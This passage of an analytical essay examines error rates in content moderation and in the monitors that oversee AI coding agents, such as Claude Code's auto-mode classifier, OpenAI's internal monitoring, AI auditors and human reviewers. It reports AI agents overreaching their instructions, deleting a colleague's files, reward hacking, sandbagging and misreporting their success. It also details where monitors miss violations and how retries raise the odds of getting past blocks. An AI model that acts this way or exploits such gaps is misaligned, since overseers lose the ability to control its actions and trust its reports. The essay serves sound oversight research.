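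Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes how a publisher of AI-generated videos used an automated tool to claim musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube took the video down, put a strike on the channel and rejected both appeals. The company dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. Until then, anyone who measured errors by successful appeals would have counted the removal as correct.

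### Where the threshold should sit

Free-expression groups emphasize wrongful removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused "all sorts of mistakes", and pointed to reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It wanted Meta to apply the lighter restrictions uniformly, not only to prominent American political topics. Averages can hide such errors, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong half the time about posts from a small group whose slang it misreads, and that group may have no other way to reach an audience.

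Child-safety and anti-abuse groups emphasize the harmful posts that moderation misses. After Meta's announcement, the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, raised concerns about the change's effect on online safety. A platform that relies on user reports acts only after someone has seen the material, and a vulnerable teenager may not report it. Reports work worst when everyone who sees a post wants it to stay up, as in a private group that trades images of abuse. The child in the image is harmed but may never know the image is there to report.

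Under the expected-cost rule, removing posts only when they are at least 95% likely to be violations treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for a rude political post, but few people would accept it for a threat to kill someone. The two sides of the disagreement are often thinking of different posts, so separate thresholds help here too. Meta already does something similar. It still searches proactively for the most serious violations, and it hides from teenagers some bullying that it might leave visible to adults.

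How much error to tolerate in moderation also depends on whether the error can be undone. A platform can hold the advertising revenue from a disputed song and pay it to whoever wins, but it can't give a candidate back the audience for a post it wrongly removed the day before an election, or make people forget a livestreamed attack. Context also matters, because the same footage of a killing may be propaganda in one post and evidence of a war crime in another. For such footage, a warning screen or a quick human review will often do less harm than automatically removing it or leaving it up.

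Even in detecting child sexual abuse, where tolerance for misses is lowest, a false positive can do serious harm. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. Google closed the father's account and refused to restore it even after the police found that no crime had occurred, as *The New York Times* reported in 2022. A match with a known abuse image is strong evidence, while a classifier's judgment of a new family photograph is much weaker. That judgment may justify withholding the image until a trained person has looked at it, but closing an account or reporting a parent to the police should require far stronger evidence.

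## Error in the monitors that check AI agents

Like a content classifier, a monitor of AI agents often has to judge what someone meant. The best-documented monitor is part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier decides instead. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026 and began making auto mode the default for most subscribers in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

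### What the classifier sees

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits to files inside the project folder because the user can review those later through version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web downloads, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. A quick check clears most of these, and a slower one examines the others.

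The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and it removes the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier got worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed less but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, though, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

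The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. It is also supposed to treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorized unless the user has said otherwise.

### Three published error rates

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

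The 17% figure is based on only nine misses, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss a larger share of those cases.

The lower miss rate for data leaks is a little surprising, since many of those attempts were disguised. One likely reason is that sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for, while deleting a branch is wrong only without permission. Anthropic's review of the misses supports this. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this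 as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

At these rates, about 17% of the classifier's blocks are justified if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and about 2% if one in 10,000 is. A false alarm typically leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

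Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Better than what?

Anthropic argues that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks altogether, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read each command before approving it. The company said in March that it had built auto mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort.

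This is a sensible way to decide whether to adopt a monitor, since no error-free option exists. But the harm depends on both the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts and the share that get through. The paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment missed about 86% of dangerous commands. Replacing them with a monitor that misses 17% reduces the harm unless the agent attempts more than five times as many dangerous commands. Attempts may well increase somewhat, because auto mode lets an agent work for hours without stopping. For a careful reviewer who misses only 5%, switching to the monitor would more than triple the harm, even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

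The relevant alternative to auto mode also changed when it became the default. In March, people had to choose it, and many of them had presumably been skipping the checks. By August, it also applied to new sessions of careful reviewers who had never changed their settings. Anthropic therefore needed to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user's review. Its evidence includes the fact that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were dangerous. The experiment with testers is much stronger evidence. So is the finding that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, since those users would realistically have had no review at all without auto mode.

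An average improvement can still leave some users worse off, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who do this keep most of the benefit of careful review for those changes.

The comparative standard's bigger weakness is that it sets no minimum. A monitor that misses 80% of violations is still better than none, and a developer could keep justifying a poor one indefinitely by pointing out how badly tired people perform. If agents attempt 100 dangerous actions a day, a monitor with a 17% miss rate lets 17 through. That may be acceptable if the actions only delete scratch files. If they could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, the operator should remove the agent's access to those records, whether or not the monitor outperforms human reviewers.

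### Serious harm in real sessions

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, based on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

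These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the safety system flags each kind. For example, it might flag 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more to flag. At the published rates, the flagged sessions would include 63 serious cases in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then be slightly worse per session, even though its rate among flagged sessions is much lower. If the system flags both kinds equally often, the published ratio also holds across all sessions.

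Users also chose their own mode. Someone who works directly on a production database may keep manual approval because a mistake would be serious, and that would raise the rate of serious harm in manual sessions even if their reviews were good. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, Anthropic graded its own product, and the grading model could miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier. The result is consistent with the experiment on testers, which avoids self-selection, so auto mode probably does outperform typical manual approval. But the size of the advantage in real use remains uncertain. Anthropic could measure it far better by randomly assigning the default mode to new accounts and counting serious harm in all their sessions.

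### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Many requests were vague about which items the user meant, and the researchers placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. Of the agent's 253 actions that changed something, 142 affected an item outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

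Of the classifier's 115 misses, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which it does not check. Such edits are usually harmless in ordinary programming, but in this test some of the files controlled which stored items existed. The classifier did check the other 91 forbidden actions, and it missed 64 of them, or 70%.

The classifier blocked 32% of the permitted actions it judged and 30% of the forbidden ones. On these requests, it was therefore no better than chance at telling the two apart. Making it stricter would have blocked more of both.

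Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their test to be difficult. The labels also differ. Anthropic's violations were actions that a person had refused or flagged. The independent test used an answer key that listed the permitted items for each request, based on their ticket number, owner and environment. Neither the agent nor the classifier had this key, though it looks like a more objective standard.

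In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and to two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of forbidden actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's commands had returned. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and the agent deleted a colleague's files. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the user had not said so.

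A monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody has given it. It could still have blocked those actions because the request was unclear, and Anthropic's instructions to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized seem to require this. But doing so would also have blocked many of the permitted actions, because the agent had often guessed at those too. When a request is ambiguous, it is usually better to ask the user.

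Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch, and had the monitors judge the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. Both rates also fell for the other two monitors, though each still missed at least 20% of violations. Both rates could fall because the added sentence gave the monitors information that distinguished forbidden actions from permitted ones.

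Stating the scope in a sentence helped the agents even more. In 384 new runs that included such a sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. However, the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, and real users would leave gaps or make mistakes. Even so, writing a clearer request takes little effort, and a comparison between auto mode, no checks and careful review leaves out this alternative.

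The table lists the miss rates for auto mode. The November rows are for a newer version than the other rows, so changes to the product may partly explain the difference between 70% and 54%.

| Actions tested | Violations | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real overreach that someone noticed | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (April) | 142 | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier judged (April) | 91 | 70% |
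| Ambiguous requests, newer version (November) | 24 | 54% |
| The same actions with the permitted scope stated (November) | 24 | 8% |

Chance also contributes to the differences. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's monitor three times without stating the scope, and it missed 13 (54%), 10 (42%) and 16 (67%) of them.

### More information and stronger models

Anthropic's decision to hide command results from its classifier seems to do more harm when the rules are clear. Suppose the user permits the agent to cancel only the user's own jobs, and the agent cancels a job by its number. The owner's name appears only in the result of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using the same procedure. Stating the scope of the agent's permission did not help with such cancellations, and the models missed 60% of the forbidden ones. When the models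 could also read the earlier results, they missed 4%. Without a stated scope, seeing those results did not reduce misses overall, because knowing who owns a job is useful only if ownership matters.

A monitor that reads everything may adopt the agent's point of view, which is the risk Anthropic was trying to avoid. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts after a group of OpenAI agents was involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes METR's warning that the reviewing model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" it was reading about. A reasonable compromise is to give the monitor facts from a source the agent does not control. Anthropic has moved in this direction. For instance, its classifier now receives the current state of the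 project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

Stronger models did not solve the problem of ambiguous requests. When Yang and colleagues substituted more capable models from the same companies, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to one of 24, but the new model refused every request for the slower, more careful check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

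A monitor can fail to apply even clear rules. Codex's monitor rates how clearly the user authorized an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it gave low authorization ratings to 76 of the 84 forbidden actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a note that the effect was small or reversible. Weighing harm this way resembles the expected-cost rule, which can justify allowing a minor violation. But here a block would probably only have made the agent retry, and the monitor had already rated the user's authorization as low.

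### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use, mainly by reviewing sessions after they end. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the company's account from March, in which a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and sent suspicious ones to people. The monitor read the whole record, including the agent's private reasoning. A review at that stage can't prevent a deletion, but it can reveal a pattern that no single command would show.

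Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. None triggered the highest severity level outside tests. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. If there were 20 million sessions, that is one moderate alert in 20,000, so the false-positive rate for these alerts cannot be much above 0.005%. People can easily investigate 1,000 alerts in five months.

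OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is a useful check, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were 30, catching all of them would still be consistent with a miss rate of almost 10%. Employees also report only what they notice. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

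According to Tarre, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the system's coverage. A later exercise by outsiders suggests that coverage depends heavily on which traffic is counted. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work inside OpenAI, partly to estimate the share of traffic monitored as of July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its general programming interface, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty. Both accounts may be right, because OpenAI's earlier figure, from March, covered coding agents.

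Incomplete coverage can matter more than the monitor's accuracy, as it did at TD Bank. If a monitor checks 85% of an operator's traffic and misses 10% of the violations in that traffic, it misses 23.5% of all violations, assuming violations are spread evenly. Halving the 10% miss rate would reduce the total to about 19%, while covering all the traffic would reduce it to 10%.

### Auditors that raise more alarms than they can justify

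A monitor has more evidence when it checks finished work, and AI auditors can do this well. Hall and Thompson tested five models on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labeled. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats the scoring of its work, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They also caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. The sandbagging figure may not hold for real cases, because researchers had typically told the agents to underperform and then removed the instruction from the transcript.

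OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a best catch rate of 98% for reward hacking and about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of about 40%. Those numbers are consistent with the 5% false-positive rate if about 3% of the runs involved reward hacking. A precision of 40% would be excellent for a bank, but it still leaves reviewers with a lot to read when one transcript can run to millions of words.

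In ordinary use, the ratio would probably be worse. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. For a violation that common, an auditor with the same error rates would raise about five false alarms for every two catches. At OpenAI's scale, a 5% false-positive rate would be unmanageable because it would produce about a million false alarms in 20 million sessions, compared with the 1,000 moderate alerts the company reported.

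Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every violation, but are very useful for estimating how common violations are. An operator can correct the estimate for known error rates. If the auditor flags 7% of runs, has a false-positive rate of 5% and catches 98% of violations, the true base rate is about (7 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or 2%. When violations are rare, though, the corrected estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 6%, the base rate is only about 1%. The auditors are therefore better suited to comparing two agents on similar tasks, where an error in the false-positive rate would affect both estimates similarly.

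Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. An operator has to decide in advance how to treat a refusal. Treating it as a pass leaves the run unchecked, while treating it as a flag can produce the many wrongful blocks that Yang and colleagues observed.

### Cheating or just failing

Many false alarms in this kind of audit come from agents that failed honestly. When an agent wrongly reports that it has finished a task, it may have faked the result or made a mistake it didn't notice, and the report can look the same either way. Honest failures are much more common than cheating, so a monitor that confuses the two will have low precision.

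In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated office task in which an agent matched orders with delivery records. The agent could see a score for its progress and could raise it without doing the work. Kezendirane replayed each run to check whether the agent had used either of two known ways to do this, so the labels did not depend on a reviewer's opinion. The labels still could not show whether the agent had meant to cheat or was confused. A small model produced 60 runs, including 14 attempts to exploit the score and 35 honest failures.

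| Monitor | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, first prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Small model, second prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| More capable model, first prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small model's prompt mostly traded one kind of error for the other. The second prompt would be a poor choice for most real uses. Its false-positive rate was about 55%, counting the honest successes it also flagged. If one run in 100 involved an exploit, it would raise more than 80 extra false alarms for each additional exploit it caught. The more capable model separated cheating from failure better than the small one did with either prompt. But its advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 exploits, and the two models differ in more than capability.

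The two fixed rules beat both models because they checked for only the two exploits that Kezendirane already knew about. A model is worth adding mainly to catch exploits that nobody has written a rule for, so Kezendirane also tested an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The more capable model flagged none of 25 new examples. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but did not classify them as manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress.

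The small model flagged all 25 runs with violations and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions the agent had never taken. When Kezendirane gave it additional, accurate evidence about each run, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest ones. An operator who counted only its correct flags would have relied on it for the kind of violation it was least able to interpret.

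## Passing doubtful cases to a second model or a person

A supervisor that flags too many harmless actions can still be useful if a more careful reviewer checks its flags before they take effect. Bank analysts review alerts this way, while platform staff review decisions later, on appeal. Claude Code's auto mode uses the same language model twice. The model first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, it examines the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

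### How the errors combine

Suppose the second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged. Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the first stage's false-positive rate and miss rate. Let $u$ be the share of its false alarms that the second stage upholds, and $r$ the share of its correct flags that the second stage releases. Together, the two stages have a false-positive rate $f$ and a miss rate $m$ of

$$f = f_1 u, \qquad m = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,r$$

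The second stage reviews only what the first stage flags, so a harmless action is blocked only if both stages get it wrong, while a violation gets through if either does. Multiplying the two false-positive rates therefore lowers the overall rate, but the misses add up. The first stage should be stricter because the second cannot catch violations that the first lets through.

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's first stage alone and for the two stages together. The last column follows from the formulas.

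| | First stage alone | Both stages | Effect of the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% | Upholds about 5% of false flags |
| Misses, real overreach | 6.6% | 17% | Releases about 11% of correct flags |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% | Releases about 4% of correct flags |

The 11% is rough because it is based on only 52 cases of real overreach. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to five or six additional misses, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large. The additional misses probably come from mistakenly inferring consent, the error behind most of the classifier's misses. A stage that answers without reasoning has less opportunity to make that error.

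Whether the second stage is worth using depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful block. Suppose 100,000 actions contain 100 violations like those in the overreach sample. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 8,500 actions and miss about seven violations. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block about 400 actions and miss 17 violations. The second stage therefore avoids about 8,100 wrongful blocks but adds ten misses, so it is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. It also takes little computation, because fewer than 9% of the actions reach it.

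A third stage would help much less. At best, it could remove the 400 wrongful blocks that remain. If it also released 10% of the correctly blocked actions, the miss rate would rise from 17% to about 25%, and the stage would be worth adding only if a miss were less than 48 times as bad as a wrongful block.

An operator who has tested two monitors separately cannot multiply their false-positive rates to get the combined rate. Two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless actions would together block 0.25% of those actions if their mistakes were unrelated, but close to 5% if the same harmless commands set off both. The operator therefore has to measure $u$ and $r$ on cases that the first monitor flagged.

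### Block, retry, pause or stop

How much harm a false positive does depends on what happens after the flag. The software can end the agent's session, pause it until a person answers, or refuse the one action and let the agent look for another way. Auto mode normally refuses the action and lets the agent continue, until it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present at that point, it ends the process.

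Suppose a classifier judges 500 harmless actions by an agent in one session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, it will wrongly block two of them on average. If every block ended the session, only about 13% of such sessions would finish. Under auto mode's limits, fewer than one in 10,000 sessions would need a person, provided that false blocks fall at random and the agent always finds another route.

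An operator can tolerate more false positives when the system can recover from a block without interrupting anyone. By the same calculation, if the operator wants 95% of these sessions to finish without an interruption and every block interrupts someone, the false-positive rate can be no higher than 0.01%. With auto mode's limits, it can be about 2.5%, more than 200 times as high. Easy recovery also lowers the best threshold for blocking. If every false alarm interrupts someone and a miss is as bad as 50 interruptions, the best threshold is about 2%. If a false alarm only causes a retry, and a retry is a twentieth as bad as an interruption, a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and the threshold falls to 0.1%.

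In practice, the agent doesn't always find another route after a denial. OpenAI reports that its coding agent reached an acceptable solution in more than half of these cases. False blocks also tend to repeat, because the second attempt often resembles the first. If each retry has a 30% chance of another false block, 9% of false blocks will be the first of three in a row, and about one in six of the 500-action sessions will need a person.

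Retries also give a violation more chances to succeed. If auto mode has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that keeps attempting the same kind of violation has a 43% chance of succeeding before it is blocked three times in a row. Both companies therefore tell the agent not to pursue the blocked outcome another way. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its reviewing agent, says that the coding agent should continue only with a "materially safer alternative" and otherwise stop and ask the user.

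OpenAI's software interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A rolling limit like this suits very long tasks better than auto mode's fixed total, because 5,000 harmless actions at a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce 20 false blocks. The fixed total, however, limits how many blocked attempts an agent can make over a whole session.

For some actions, even three attempts may be too many. Anthropic has made sending code or secrets to outside parties a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

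### How often people catch a dangerous command

All these arrangements eventually pass doubtful cases to a person. Anthropic tested how well people do this job in an experiment published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect. Auto mode judged the same commands.

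The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that the testers blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had also checked everything auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If they had instead been able to overrule its blocks, and had decided as they did in the experiment, the catch rate would have fallen to 13%. A person who sees that a monitor has blocked something would presumably look harder than a tester who sees an ordinary prompt, so 13% is probably too pessimistic. But the person would have to do much better to be worth consulting. Suppose a block has a 17% chance of being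 correct and a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. Even ignoring the time it takes, asking someone who approves every harmless action reduces the expected harm only if that person also catches at least 90% of the violations.

Anthropic's setting was artificial, since the testers weren't working on their own code. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Their catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, but this may be partly because people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points.

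Reports from real use support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command that didn't reveal its effect, such as an instruction to run a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often review works.

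People do better when violations are common and the prompt describes them in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Others reviewed only the ten actions that a model had escalated, which included all seven violations, and blocked 53.9%. Removing the eight harmless prompts therefore didn't raise the catch rate, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals were also a matter of preference. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind.

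Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When researchers make targets rare, miss rates rise from about 10% to between 30% and 40%, mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. When a person reviews the cases an earlier stage has flagged, the share that are violations equals that stage's precision. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, auto mode's first stage would give the reviewer about one violation in every 92 flags, and both stages together would give one in six. Filtering may therefore help reviewers miss fewer violations as well as save them time, although approving commands differs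 from searching images and Yan found no such benefit.

### What the reviewer sees

A prompt can also omit the information that would reveal a violation. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and several steps later the agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has put the raw invoices in the file. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four designs for such prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions.

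| Reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With the last design, reviewers stopped 37 more of the 120 unsafe requests than with the first and refused seven more of the 120 harmless ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. Most of the gain came from giving them more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than a real reviewer would see.

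The better prompts took twice as long to read, so an operator who adopts them has to send each reviewer fewer cases. In an hour, a reviewer could make about 220 decisions with the short description or about 108 with the combined effect. The longer prompts are probably still the better choice, because reading 108 well-chosen cases carefully will usually catch more than reading 220 carelessly, if the monitor can rank cases well enough to choose them.

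A reviewer who has worked alongside the agent may also have trouble disagreeing with it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with a coding agent. When more than one option was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned which one the agent favored, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Deferring on a choice between reasonable options is less serious than approving a dangerous command, but the result suggests that a reviewer should see the facts of an action before the agent's argument for it.

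People are most useful when they have information the monitor lacks, particularly about what they wanted. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users can judge a plan against their goals, and they have better information about those goals than any classifier does. They can use the same information to answer a question such as "Did you mean the branches on the shared server as well?" When users are asked to approve a line of code, they mostly have to spot dangers, which the classifier does better.

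### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each review makes the next one less careful, sending more cases to a person can let more violations through. Turan built a simulation of this effect in June 2026, using the 125 difficult commands described earlier. An automated guard gives each command a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous command up to a capacity $C$, and after that becomes less reliable with each further case:

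$$\text{reliability after } \ell \text{ reviews} = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous command in the first 25 cases. Fatigue then lowers the catch rate by two percentage points with each case, until it levels off at 20% from the 65th case onward. If the guard escalates all 125 commands, the reviewer judges almost half of them at that 20% rate.

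| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous commands let through at that share | Let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under Turan's cost matrix, assuming a perfect reviewer greatly understates the cost of escalation. A miss costs 5 or 50, depending on its severity, and each escalation costs 1 unless the command needed approval. On the 125 commands, allowing everything would cost 1,810, and escalating everything to a perfect reviewer would cost 73. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets through 57% of the dangerous commands, which raises the cost of escalating everything to about 1,100 if the misses are spread evenly over the two dangerous classes. At the best escalation rate, the cost is about 800.

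Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. Turan's three AI personas agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.52), and their majority view matched Turan's own labels for 74% of the commands. Judged by those labels, even a fresh reviewer would make many mistakes, but the simulated reviewer starts out making none.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell by about 70% over 50 prompts, roughly as steeply as in Turan's simulation. But it started at 17%, below the 20% that Turan treats as complete exhaustion. A lighter load could at best restore such reviewers to 17%, so limiting load is worthwhile only if the operator also gives reviewers better evidence and cases that deserve their attention.

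### Load ceilings

The simplest way to protect reviewers is to limit how many cases they receive. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and period of time. To check the limit, it suggests tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted tests they catch. The last measure is the most informative, because a reviewer who quickly approves everything may be careless or may just have had easy cases, and planted tests help show which.

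Suppose a company's reviewers stay alert for 50 cases a session, and its agents take 100,000 actions a day, 100 of them violations. If every flag from auto mode's first stage went to a person, the company would need about 172 sessions a day. If only flags that survived both stages did, it would need about ten. If the agents resolved 90% of those flags by finding another route, one session would be enough. Most of the reduction comes from the second stage and from agents finding other routes, so the company should improve those before hiring more reviewers.

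Hiring alone is unlikely to keep up with what agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even nontechnical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

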